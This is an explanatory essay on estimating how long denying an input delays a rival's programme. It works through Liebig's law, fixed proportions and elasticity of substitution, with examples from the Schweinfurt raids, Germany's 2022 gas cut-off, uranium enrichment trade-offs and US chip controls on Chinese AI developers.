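# Estimating a rival's delay when a denied input can be replaced: uranium, AI chips and the elasticity of substitution

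## Delay estimates and limiting inputs

A delay estimate is a forecast of how much longer a rival will take to build something because another government has denied it an input it needs. The rival may be building an atomic bomb or an AI model of a given ability, and the denied input may be an ore, a machine or a component. American officials made such forecasts in the 1940s as they tried to work out when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and governments make them today about China and AI chips.

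Officials use delay estimates to judge roughly how long an advantage will last, and so how much time they have to build defences, negotiate or press ahead. They also use them to judge whether a control is worth the lost export sales, the effort of persuading allies, and the risk of giving the target a reason to build its own industry. A control that costs exporters ten billion dollars is much easier to justify if it delays the target by three years than by three months.

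Some of these forecasts are based only on the scarcity of the denied input, with the date calculated from how much the rival needs and how much is available each year. Such a single-chokepoint estimate holds only if the rival can neither make do with less of the input nor find more of it.

### Delay and lag

Delay is how much later a rival reaches a fixed capability than it would have without the denial. It differs from lag, which is how far the rival is behind the leader at a given moment.

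Suppose the leader reaches some capability on 1 January 2030, and the rival would reach it on 1 January 2031 if nothing interfered. The leader's government cuts off an input, and the rival arrives on 1 July 2032 instead. The delay is 18 months. The rival's lag behind the leader is 30 months, but it would have been 12 months without the denial, so treating the whole lag as the effect of the denial overstates that effect by 12 months. The lag also depends on the leader's own pace. If the leader had reached the capability only on 1 July 2032, the lag would be zero and the delay would still be 18 months.

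The best-known figures on China and AI measure how far Chinese models lag behind the frontier. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

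That article responded to the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's results show how much China's apparent lag depends on the task. It beat the leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of hacking ability. On a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so on 20.

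None of these figures measures the delay caused by chip controls. Measuring it requires knowing when Chinese companies would have reached the same point with all the chips they wanted. Nobody can observe that date, so a forecaster has to estimate it from assumptions about how inputs turn into output.

### The scarcest nutrient

The simplest such view is Liebig's law of the minimum, which comes from farming. It holds that the nutrient scarcest relative to a crop's needs sets the yield. A field with enough nitrogen for eight tonnes of wheat but enough phosphorus for only five will yield five tonnes. Adding nitrogen doesn't change that, but adding phosphorus raises the yield until it reaches eight tonnes, where nitrogen becomes the limit.

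The law of the minimum is named after the German chemist Justus von Liebig, who stated it in 1855, but *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999) traced it to an 1828 article by the agronomist Carl Sprengel. Sprengel wrote that a plant that needs 12 substances will not grow if one is missing and will grow poorly if one is too scarce. Liebig added that, other conditions being equal, yield rises in proportion to the minerals in the manure. Forecasters borrow this part because it turns a shortage of a given size into a loss of the same size. *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* (Tang and Riley, 2021) gives a modern version, in which the most limiting nutrient at a given moment constrains growth. Scientists have questioned the law's validity for almost as long as it has existed.

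Economists have the same idea under the name of fixed proportions, or Leontief production, after the economist Wassily Leontief. Each unit of output needs a set amount of every input, and

output = the smallest of (amount of each input ÷ amount needed per unit of output).

Suppose one unit of a product takes 5 tonnes of material and 200 days of skilled work, and a programme has 100 tonnes and 6,000 days. The material allows 20 units and the labour 30, so the programme makes 20 and a third of its labour sits idle. A 20 per cent cut in material, to 80 tonnes, reduces output by 20 per cent, to 16 units. Doubling the workforce would not raise output. Under fixed proportions, a component worth a hundredth of the budget can limit output as much as one worth half of it.

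If the programme needs 20 units in all, at five tonnes of material each, and its yearly supply falls from 100 tonnes to 50, it finishes in two years instead of one, and the forecaster reports a delay of one year. This estimate assumes that output can rise no faster than the supply of the denied input, whatever else the rival adds.

Fixed proportions are a sensible assumption in some settings. *Global supply chains amplify economic costs of future extreme heat risk* uses them to model firms during heatwaves, because firms cannot easily find replacement inputs in so short a time. The assumption also suits a single, settled production method. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva (2021), in *Resource competition and technological diversity*, define a technology as one particular manufacturing method, and so expect that the resources it consumes cannot replace one another. But a weapons programme lasts for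 years, and its managers can switch to a different method.

### How readily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. It is defined using the rate of exchange, which is the amount of a second input needed to make up for one lost unit of the first. This rate usually worsens as more of the first input is replaced. For example, a household that wants to burn less heating oil can seal its windows at little cost, but saving more oil means insulating the roof, which costs more, and then buying a new boiler. The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs divided by the percentage change in the rate of exchange between them, with output held constant. If the elasticity is 0.5, shifting the mix by 10 per cent worsens the rate by about 20 per cent. If it is 2, the same shift worsens the rate by about 5 per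 cent.

Left and right shoes have an elasticity of substitution of zero. They must be used in fixed proportions, because no number of left shoes makes up for a missing right one. Machinery and labour have an elasticity of one for a gardening firm that uses 10 per cent more machinery per hour of labour when wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines. The share of its spending that goes to each stays the same. Brown and white eggs have a very high elasticity for anyone baking a cake, who will switch entirely to save a few pence.

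These numbers apply better to partial shortages than to total ones. In the formula economists most often use, production can continue without an input only if the elasticity is above one. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), a study of how Germany coped with the loss of Russian gas, calculates that when an input is a small part of total cost, even a very low elasticity prevents most of the damage a partial shortage would cause at an elasticity of zero.

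Elasticities also grow with time. Converting a glass-melting furnace from gas to fuel oil takes time, but a German firm did it during the gas crisis. A forecaster therefore needs to know the adjustment time, which is how long it takes to bring a replacement into use, as well as the elasticity. A replacement that takes four years to arrive doesn't help a rival who could finish in three years without it.

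### Using less and getting more

A rival short of an input can use less of it (substitution) or get more of it (a supply response). Germany did both after the American air force bombed the ball-bearing factories around Schweinfurt between August and October 1943. Allied analysts had picked ball bearings as an essential input, and those factories held about half of Germany's capacity. The raids largely destroyed the factories, with heavy losses of aircraft and crew, but had almost no observed effect on German war production.

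*Economic Warfare*, a VoxEU column by the economist Mark Harrison, gives the explanation that Mançur Olson worked out in the 1960s. Many German machines had ball bearings where plain bearings would do, so engineers substituted plain ones and kept the ball bearings for the jobs that required them. The authorities also moved labour and capital into rebuilding bearing plants in scattered places that were harder to hit, which was a supply response rather than substitution. Olson blamed the analysts' error on models with fixed coefficients, such as Leontief's, in which losing any "essential" commodity must be crippling because nothing can replace it. He still saw some use in economic warfare. He thought adaptation worked best in a rich economy, where any commodity has plenty of inessential uses to give up, and when the attacker interrupted only part of the supply.

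Germany's gas crisis of 2022 gives a rough idea of the size of the two responses. Russia had supplied about 55 per cent of German gas imports, and by September 2022 it supplied none. German gas consumption from July 2022 to March 2023 was only about 20 per cent lower than in earlier years, because importers bought from other countries, partly as liquefied gas through Dutch terminals. Industry cut its use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. Trade unions and business associations had paid for studies that forecast output losses of between 6 and 12 per cent. Output actually shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Moll and colleagues, who took part in the debate they are judging, admit that actual growth is not the same as growth relative to a year without the cut-off, though a loss of 12 per cent would still have been hard to miss.

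A forecaster has to treat the supply response and substitution separately because they have different limits. The supply response depends on who else sells the input and how fast new production can start, and the denying side may be able to block both. Substitution depends on the rival's own engineers and the resources it can divert from the rest of its economy.

The distinction between a supply response and substitution depends on the stage of production. If a reactor needs 100 tonnes of uranium metal, miners must dig 10,000 tonnes of ore that is 1 per cent uranium, or 100,000 tonnes of ore that is 0.1 per cent uranium, ignoring losses in processing. The reactor's operators receive the same 100 tonnes either way, so to them the use of poorer ore is a supply response. At the mine it is substitution, because extra miners, crushing machinery and chemicals have replaced rich ore. A forecaster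 should count this adjustment once, at either stage, but the common mistake is to count it at neither. The reactor engineer correctly reports that the design needs 100 tonnes of uranium and will run on nothing else, and the forecaster then applies that zero elasticity of substitution to the whole programme.

An economy can use less of an input even when individual production processes cannot. A chemical company that cannot make ammonia without gas, for example, can buy the ammonia abroad. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms which each use inputs in strictly fixed proportions can add up to an economy with an elasticity of substitution of one. Moll and colleagues found German industrialists concluding that the economy had no flexibility in its use of gas because their own furnaces had almost none.

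### Uranium and AI chips

Every early atomic bomb programme began with natural uranium. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A programme can separate out the uranium-235, a process called enrichment, or it can put natural uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium that can be used in a bomb. Both routes need thousands of tonnes of ore unless the ore is very rich. In the 1940s the richest known deposit was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, and in 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint body to buy up foreign supplies. Neither route has a practical replacement for uranium, but the amount needed can vary. An enrichment plant whose waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 uses about 218 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of bomb-grade product.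 Reducing the uranium-235 in the waste to 0.2 per cent lowers this to about 176 kilograms but takes roughly 18 per cent more separation work. The Soviet Union, which the Western purchases were meant to keep short of ore, tested its first bomb in August 1949.

AI has a longer supply chain, with more places to apply pressure. It starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Chip factories, especially TSMC's in Taiwan, use these machines to make processors designed by companies such as Nvidia. Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Most HBM comes from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron. Data centres connect thousands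 of finished chips to provide compute, the computing power that companies use to develop, train and run AI models. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and added HBM in December 2024, while the Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China altogether. Chinese developers are short of compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even so, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper on China's industrial strategy, found that Chinese companies were working close to the frontier, partly because they often publish models for others to build on.

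## Finding the assumptions in a single-chokepoint estimate

To build a single-chokepoint estimate, a forecaster picks the denied input, estimates how much of it the rival has in stock and can get each year, and works out how much the rival's goal requires. Then

years to reach the goal = (units of output needed × input per unit − stock) ÷ yearly supply.

Suppose a rival wants 40 missiles, and each guidance system needs 3 kilograms of a rare metal, so the rival needs 120 kilograms in all. It has 30 kilograms stockpiled and a small mine that produces 30 kilograms a year, and until now it could import another 60 kilograms a year. With imports, it would get the remaining 90 kilograms in one year. Without them, it needs three years, so the forecaster reports a two-year delay.

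That answer assumes that only the metal was holding the rival back. If the rocket engine would take two years to develop anyway, the rival could not have had its missiles in one year even with the imports, and the denial delays it by one year instead of two.

### Six premises

The estimate also depends on six premises about what the rival can do. You can find each one by asking a specific question, and a specific sign indicates when it is false.

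| Premise | Question to ask | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The input is essential. | Which uses would stop without it, and which would only become dearer or worse? | Much of the supply goes to jobs that a simpler part or material used to do. |
| Each unit of output needs a fixed amount. | How much does the most frugal producer use, and how much ends up as scrap? | Producers of the same thing use different amounts. |
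| Poorer quality will not do. | What would the rival have to add to make a worse grade work? | Someone has used the worse grade before, or the rival is testing it. |
| Supply is known and cannot grow. | How did the analysts measure the stock, and what could new production deliver before the forecast date? | The rival is prospecting, building plants or buying through third countries. |
| There is one route to the goal. | Which other methods did the leader consider, and why did it drop them? | The leader dropped a method because it was expensive, not because it failed. |
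| The rival will pay no more than we would. | What is the rival giving up elsewhere for this programme? | The programme has first call on workers, money and materials. |

Small errors in these premises can change the estimated date a lot. If the missile engineers waste less metal and need only 2.4 kilograms per guidance system, the total need falls by 20 per cent, to 96 kilograms. The wait falls by 27 per cent, from 3 years to 2.2, because the 30 kilograms in store now cover a larger part of the need. If the rival also opens a second mine of the same size after one year, it will have 60 kilograms by then and will collect the last 36 at 60 kilograms a year, finishing after about 1.6 years. The delay has then shrunk from two years to about seven months, although the rival has found no replacement for the metal.

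A producer's current use of an input is a poor guide to how much it needs. In 1942 American air force analysts asked US railway experts how much railway capacity the country could lose and still keep its armies effectively deployed. The experts said that the railways were already strained and that any loss would be serious. After further study, the analysts estimated that the country could lose almost a third without harming the war effort, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the air force's official history. The experts had described the railways' existing traffic, much of which had little to do with the war.

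A poorer substitute is often good enough, though it has drawbacks. According to Harrison, Germans under the Allied blockade in the First World War used barley, oats and maize meal in place of wheat flour, and flax, hemp and wood fibre in place of raw cotton. German industry also produced one denied input another way, making synthetic nitrates to replace the natural ones it had imported. These measures had limits, and hunger-related illness was widespread in Germany by 1917 and 1918.

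When forecasters know little about a rival's supply, they tend to fill the gap with facts about their own country. American planners in the Second World War thought a shortage of machine tools might eventually hurt Germany because they assumed that German firms, like American ones, replaced their tools quickly and kept few spares. But German firms treated machine tools as long-term investments and had built up a comfortable reserve, and German industry as a whole never came close to running short. With rubber, the planners overestimated Germany's supply. They expected recycled scrap and ships that slipped through the blockade to provide about a third of it, but imports turned out to be negligible. Checking the assumptions can therefore lengthen an estimated delay as well as shorten it.

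The assumption about price is easy to miss because it rarely appears in the calculation. A forecaster who counts only commercially worthwhile deposits will leave out ore that costs ten times the market price to process, just as a mining company would. But a government that wants a weapon badly enough may mine that ore anyway, and this possibility mattered a great deal for American estimates of the Soviet uranium supply.

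### The plan to bomb the ball-bearing plants

The 1943 raids on Schweinfurt are a useful test of these premises because their planners had thought carefully about how an economy adapts. In March 1943 the Committee of Operations Analysts, a group of officers and civilians who advised the head of the US Army Air Forces, General Henry Arnold, ranked ball bearings second among German targets, after aircraft plants. All high-speed machinery needed bearings, and Schweinfurt was a concentrated target. British and American experts believed that manufacturers had not stockpiled bearings and could not practically do so, and that only the larger plants could make a full range, which would make lost output harder to replace. The committee could not time the effect exactly but expected it to begin within a month. The targets in the bombing plan that followed accounted for 76 per cent of bearing production.

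The Economic Objectives Unit, an American team in London that advised the air force on targets, estimated how long Germany's forces would take to shrink if it lost its supply of bearings. *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, the economist Walt Rostow's account of the unit's work, reproduces part of its report of April 1943. The unit assumed that the number of weapons in service rose with production and fell with losses. Germany had 2,000 front-line fighters and was losing 650 a month, so if fighter production stopped, half of them would be gone in about a month and a half. But bearings in stock and weapons already on the production line would delay this, so the unit estimated that the fighter force would take at least five months to halve after bearing production ended. For tanks, of which Germany had 10,000 and was losing 1,000 a month, it estimated nine months.

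These dates come from a single-chokepoint calculation, which assumes that weapons production stops when the bearings run out. The unit called its assumptions optimistic, and the planners knew that a real economy would behave differently. The committee routinely asked about Germany's minimum requirements, spare plants, stockpiles and substitutes. It judged, for example, that destroying half of Germany's steel plants would have little effect on the German military effort within a year. Rostow recalls that the planning team thought Germany would almost certainly protect fighter production from a bearing shortage.

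The planners had asked most of the right questions, but the official history concludes that they somewhat overestimated how vulnerable the bearing plants were and underestimated how far Germany could economise on bearings, and possibly how many it could stock.

### What the raids did

On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 did not return. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945), an official study based on captured records and interviews with German officials, found that the town's bearing production in September was 35 per cent of its earlier level. If Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings and output elsewhere was unchanged, national output fell by about a third. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* puts the town's share at nearly two-thirds, which would make the national loss about 43 per cent. Both figures are well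 below the 76 per cent in the plan. A second raid on 14 October again caused severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

The German government used those months to appoint an official with unlimited priority to requisition workers and materials for the bearing industry. The bombs had wrecked the factory buildings but done much less damage to the machines inside, so production could restart sooner than one would expect from the ruins. Manufacturers switched to plain bearings and also drew on substantial stocks, which the Allied experts had said did not exist.

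Bearing production did not return to its earlier level until the autumn of 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production, but it agreed with the planners that Germany could not fight without an adequate supply of bearings. The planners wrongly assumed that an adequate supply was close to the amount Germany had been using.

German arms output is consistent with the Survey's finding but does not prove it. In *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, Harrison (2020) describes an index of German arms production that rose from 100 in early 1942 to a little over 230 by mid-1943, stayed flat until early 1944, then rose above 300 by that summer. The historian Adam Tooze attributes the pause mainly to the British bombing of the Ruhr, Germany's centre of coal and steel, between March and July 1943. The pause also overlaps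 with the Schweinfurt raids, so the dates alone could suggest that a lack of bearings caused it.

Harrison points out that isolating the effect of one raid would require a model of the whole German war economy, and nobody has built one. The figures rule out the collapse that some planners hoped for, but Germany might have made somewhat more weapons without the raids.

When German firms recovered by rebuilding damaged plants in scattered places, they also lost the savings from large factories and depended more on the railways. German sources estimated that dispersal alone reduced the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. An analyst who counted only the weapons produced would miss most of that loss.

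Schweinfurt is therefore strong evidence against the assumption that output falls in proportion to the denied input, but weaker evidence about what a longer denial would have done, because the bombers stayed away while the plants recovered. Allied bombers later attacked synthetic oil plants again each time the Germans repaired them, and Olson treated German oil as an exception to his argument.

### Essential uses

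Olson first addressed the subject in a 1962 article on choosing bombing targets. He turned its argument into a general principle in his 1963 book, *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage*. In a passage quoted in Harrison's VoxEU column, he wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury", not the type of good. In other words, only uses are essential, and a country can usually supply them in several ways.

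The principle holds because people put a plentiful good into every job worth its price, vital or trivial, and give up the least valuable jobs first when supplies shrink. Imagine a country that uses 100 tonnes of copper a year: 30 in shells and military radios, 40 in machinery and telephone cables, and 30 in roofs and saucepans. If it loses 30 tonnes and its government can control who gets the rest, it gives up the roofs and saucepans. A forecaster who calls copper essential and predicts 30 per cent fewer shells has valued the lost tonnes by copper's most important use, although they came from its least important one. A loss of 80 tonnes would cut into the copper for shells and radios, because the other uses total only 70 tonnes.

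German industry behaved in roughly this way. British investigators compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped, using monthly production figures from April 1943 to June 1944. Total output in the bombed towns was 13.7 per cent below the level implied by the comparison, but war production was only 6 per cent below, and that gap narrowed with time. The investigators concluded that Germany was getting better at shifting the damage onto civilian industry. Harrison, who reports the comparison, notes that its details remain unpublished, so nobody can check how well matched the two groups of towns were.

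Food looks like the hardest case for Olson, because everyone has to eat. Before the First World War, many people expected a naval blockade to defeat Britain quickly. The Russian banker Ivan Bloch forecast that England would run out of food after three months of war. During the war, the German high command expected unrestricted submarine warfare to starve Britain out within weeks. The submarines sank a great many ships, but British farmers grew more food, and households ate less meat and sugar and more bread and potatoes, without any loss of nutrition.

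In 1939 Britain still imported nearly two-thirds of the calories its people ate, including over three-quarters of its wheat and flour, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first nine months, and extra home production made up for only part of the loss. Even so, calories per person stayed about the same throughout the war, and after a dip at the end of 1939 food stocks never fell below their pre-war level. The government rationed the more luxurious foods but never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war.

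Several countries that had been much closer to feeding themselves did worse. Olson argued that they were poorer and so had less to give up, or that their markets were too fragmented to move food to where it was needed. A rival's dependence on imports is therefore a poor measure of how much a blockade will hurt it, because its wealth and ability to redirect supplies also matter.

Olson was writing about whole economies, and his principle applies less to a programme that already takes nearly all of a country's supply of an input. In the 1940s uranium had only minor civilian uses, such as colouring glass and pottery, so a government could not free much of it for bombs by ending those uses. AI chips have many more uses, and a company short of them can switch some from recommending videos to training a model.

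### Why analysts make this mistake

Part of the explanation is what analysts can measure. Rostow's colleagues studied targets building by building and cleaned a pile of German ball bearings to read the markings. They could learn a good deal from photographs and captured parts about where Germany made its bearings, but no photograph could show how an engineer would redesign a gearbox once the plants were gone. The forecaster therefore has a good estimate for the denied input but no comparable estimate for the rival's response, and leaving the response out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero.

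Even accurate expert advice can reinforce the error. The London analysts visited British factories and asked the managers which sections mattered most. A manager can correctly report that a production line will stop without bearings, just as German industrialists reported in 2022 that their furnaces needed gas. The manager is less likely to know how many machines in other factories could run on something simpler. The Committee of Operations Analysts was badly placed to find out, because its members included a banker and a historian but no specialist in industrial engineering or management.

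*War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) traces American target selection to Leontief's work on how industries supply one another. Leontief spent part of the war at the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency whose research branch provided the first members of the Economic Objectives Unit. His method is good at finding components that many industries buy, such as ball bearings. But it assumes that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so it can't show which buyers could manage with less.

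Finally, the people who decide on a denial want a number. Air force studies in 1942 found that German industries had more slack than most people thought, which seemed defeatist to some observers. That December, Arnold ordered an estimate of the date by which bombing would have weakened Germany enough for an invasion of western Europe. The Committee of Operations Analysts replied in March 1943 that it could not give one, because it did not know how many bombers would be available and had too little experience to judge how they would perform. Neither reason concerned Germany's ability to adapt. In April the Economic Objectives Unit answered a query from Arnold with its figures of five months for fighters and nine for tanks.

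## Calculating delay when a missing input can be partly replaced

American analysts in London estimated the effect of bombing Germany's ball-bearing plants. They had figures for Germany's fighters and its monthly losses, but none for how far plain bearings could replace ball bearings. Figures for how well one input can replace another are usually hard to get. Reactor fuel is an exception, because engineers can calculate exactly how much extra enrichment work makes up for a shortage of uranium.

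### Trading uranium for separation work

Many civil reactors run on uranium that is about 4.5 per cent uranium-235. To make it, an enrichment plant divides natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, into fuel and waste. The plant's operators choose how much uranium-235 to leave in the waste.

One kilogram of this fuel contains 45 grams of uranium-235. If the waste is 0.3 per cent uranium-235, it contains another 28 grams, so the plant needs 73 grams in all, the amount in 10.2 kilograms of natural uranium. If the waste is 0.2 per cent uranium-235, it contains only 15 grams, and the plant needs 8.4 kilograms of natural uranium.

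Recovering the extra grams takes more separation work. Plant operators count this work in separative work units, which the US Energy Information Administration calls the standard measure of enrichment services.

| Uranium-235 left in waste | Natural uranium per kg of fuel | Separation work per kg of fuel | Extra work to save one more kg of uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 10.2 kg | 6.2 units | 0.5 units |
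| 0.25% | 9.2 kg | 6.9 units | 0.8 units |
| 0.20% | 8.4 kg | 7.7 units | 1.3 units |

Going from the top row to the bottom saves 18 per cent of the uranium and takes 23 per cent more separation work. The last column shows the rate of exchange between separation work and uranium, which worsens quickly. The uranium consultancy UxC calculates that a plant needs about 0.34 units of separation work per kilogram of uranium saved when it lowers the uranium-235 content of the waste from 0.35 to 0.34 per cent, but more than one unit when it goes from 0.23 to 0.22 per cent. The saving also has a physical limit, because each kilogram of fuel would still need 6.3 kilograms of natural uranium even if the waste held no uranium-235.

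These figures give an elasticity of substitution of about 0.44. Between the top and bottom rows, the uranium used per unit of separation work falls from 1.64 to 1.09 kilograms, while the rate of exchange rises from 0.51 to 1.29 units. The elasticity is the first percentage change divided by the second, calculated with logarithms because the changes are large.

Prices determine where a plant starts on this scale. In 2025 American buyers paid an average of $58.46 per pound for uranium and $108.70 per unit of separation work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Uranium prices steady as EIA releases annual market report* (2026). The uranium price is for a pound of oxide, so a kilogram of uranium itself costs about $152. At those prices, lowering the uranium-235 left in the waste from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent saves $274 of uranium per kilogram of fuel and costs $159 in separation work. A plant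 that pays such prices should already be running near 0.2 per cent, so it could save little more uranium if someone cut off its supply.

The plant also needs spare capacity. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Can enrichment substitute for uranium?*, the world could in theory have responded to an earlier rise in uranium prices by using 15 per cent less uranium and about five million more units of separation work a year, but the real saving was likely to be substantially smaller. One reason is that extra demand raises the price of separation work, which, as UxC points out, encourages operators to leave more uranium-235 in the waste. New plants also take years to build. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* lists world capacity of 61.5 million units in 2022 and 62.9 million for 2025, a rise of about 2 per cent in three years.

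### The constant-elasticity formula

For most inputs nobody can derive the trade-off from physics, so economists assume that the elasticity stays the same however much of the input is missing. This gives the constant-elasticity formula, which Moll and colleagues used for German gas. Written to compare output with its level before the denial, it is

output = [s × g^r + (1 − s) × x^r]^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ.

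- Output is the programme's pace as a fraction of its earlier pace.
- s is the input share, the fraction of total cost that went to the denied input before the denial.
- g is the fraction of the denied input that the rival still gets, including any supply response.
- x is the quantity of all other inputs compared with before, so it equals 1 if the rival adds nothing.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution.
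- r has no meaning of its own. It is a number calculated from σ to keep the formula short.

Suppose the denied input has a 10 per cent share, its supply halves, and the elasticity is 0.5. Then r is −1. The first term is 0.1 × 0.5^(−1), or 0.2, and the second is 0.9. Their sum is 1.1, and raising that to the power −1 gives 0.91, so the programme runs at 91 per cent of its old pace.

The formula must be replaced at two values of the elasticity σ. When σ is 1, output = g^s × x^(1−s). When σ is 0, output is the smaller of g and x, which is the fixed-proportions rule used in all single-chokepoint estimates.

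### A four-year programme with half its supply

The next table applies the formula to a programme that would have taken four years. The denied input has a 10 per cent share, and its supply halves on the first day and stays at that level. The rival does not increase its other inputs.

| Elasticity | Pace compared with before | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.0 years | 4 years |
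| 0.05 | 56% | 7.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.1 | 64% | 6.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.2 | 80% | 5.0 years | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 91% | 4.4 years | 5 months |
| 1 | 93% | 4.3 years | 3 months |

The top row is the single-chokepoint estimate. An elasticity of 0.1, at which replacement is still very difficult, shortens that delay by almost two years. Most of the difference in delay occurs at low elasticities, and going from 0.5 to 1 changes it by only about six weeks. A forecaster should therefore put far more effort into distinguishing 0.1 from 0.3 than 0.5 from 1.

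A determined government will usually add other inputs too. At an elasticity of 0.5, it can restore the original pace by using 12.5 per cent more of everything else. At 0.1, adding more barely helps. Even unlimited labour and machinery would bring the finishing date forward by less than a week, because for any elasticity below 1 output can never exceed

g × s^(−σ/(1−σ)).

With a 10 per cent share and an elasticity of 0.1, this limit is 1.29 times the fraction of the input that still arrives. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is ten times that fraction. The rival therefore still faces a ceiling when the elasticity is low, but a higher one than under fixed proportions.

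### How much still gets through

If the denial is total, g is zero, and the formula gives zero output at any elasticity of 1 or less, so the programme never finishes, however small the input's share of the cost. At an elasticity of 2, the four-year programme would take 4.9 years with none of the input.

Few denials are total, since rivals have stockpiles, smugglers and some production of their own. The size of this leak matters as much as the elasticity. Here is the same four-year programme with different amounts getting through:

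| Fraction still arriving | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 years | 6.2 years | 4.4 years | 4.3 years |
| One quarter | 16 years | 12.4 years | 5.2 years | 4.6 years |
| One tenth | 40 years | 31 years | 7.6 years | 5.0 years |
| One hundredth | 400 years | 310 years | 44 years | 6.3 years |
| None | never | never | never | never |

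At an elasticity of 0.5, blocking half of the supply delays the rival by five months. Raising the blocked share from 50 to 90 per cent adds more than three years. A government whose controls have done little so far therefore can't conclude that tighter ones would also do little. A forecaster who estimates the elasticity carefully but guesses how much is smuggled may still be wrong by years.

The bottom rows are less reliable than the top ones because they assume the elasticity stays constant even in a severe shortage. Geerolf (2023), in *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian gas embargo*, argues that it probably falls as a shortage deepens. A chemical company can find another fuel for its heaters, but it can't easily replace the gas it turns into chemicals, so further savings are harder once the heaters have switched. Substitution is also limited in the uranium example, which requires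 at least 6.3 kilograms. But a severe shortage may push a rival into an entirely different method, which would raise the elasticity.

### The German gas forecasts

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a useful test of the formula, because economists who disagreed about substitution published their numbers beforehand. In *What if?* (2024), Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues report their forecast of 7 March 2022, made less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, that a cut-off would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 per cent of GDP in the first year, compared with a year without one. They assumed that Germany would still lack 30 per cent of its gas after finding other suppliers. With an input share of about 1 per cent and an elasticity of 0.1, the formula gave a loss of 2.3 per cent of national spending, which they rounded up to 3 per cent to allow for effects it leaves out, such as households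 spending less when their bills rise. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

Moll and colleagues later used a 20 per cent cut in an input to show how much the elasticity matters. If the elasticity is zero, output also falls by 20 per cent. At 0.05 it falls by 2.7 per cent, and at 1 by 0.2 per cent.

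That comparison is correct, but it depends on the size of the cut. Geerolf put a 30 per cent cut into the same formula and got a loss of 11.3 per cent at an elasticity of 0.05, and 15.3 per cent at 0.04. The loss jumps because the formula puts an upper limit on output. With a 1 per cent share and an elasticity of 0.05, output can't exceed 1.27 times the gas supply, both measured relative to their earlier levels. The economy can therefore lose about a fifth of its gas with little loss of output, but beyond that, output falls almost in proportion to the gas supply.

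Krebs (2022), in *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, reached a much gloomier forecast with an approach close to fixed proportions:

1. Russia supplied 430 terawatt-hours of the 912 that Germany used in a year. Other suppliers could replace 140, leaving a gap of 290.
2. Homes and power stations could save 160, so manufacturers would have to save the other 130, or 53 per cent of their gas.
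3. A fifth of gas-dependent production could switch fuels, saving 49. The rest, worth 4 per cent of GDP, would have to cut both gas and output by 41 per cent, a loss of 1.6 per cent of GDP.
4. Customers of those factories would then run short of chemicals, glass and metal. Krebs multiplied the loss by between two and five to allow for this, which gave 3.2 to 8 per cent.
5. Weaker consumer demand could bring the total to 12 per cent.

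In a second scenario, Krebs assumed that Germany could import another 50 terawatt-hours, about 5 per cent of its yearly use. This reduced the loss before demand effects to between 1.2 and 3 per cent.

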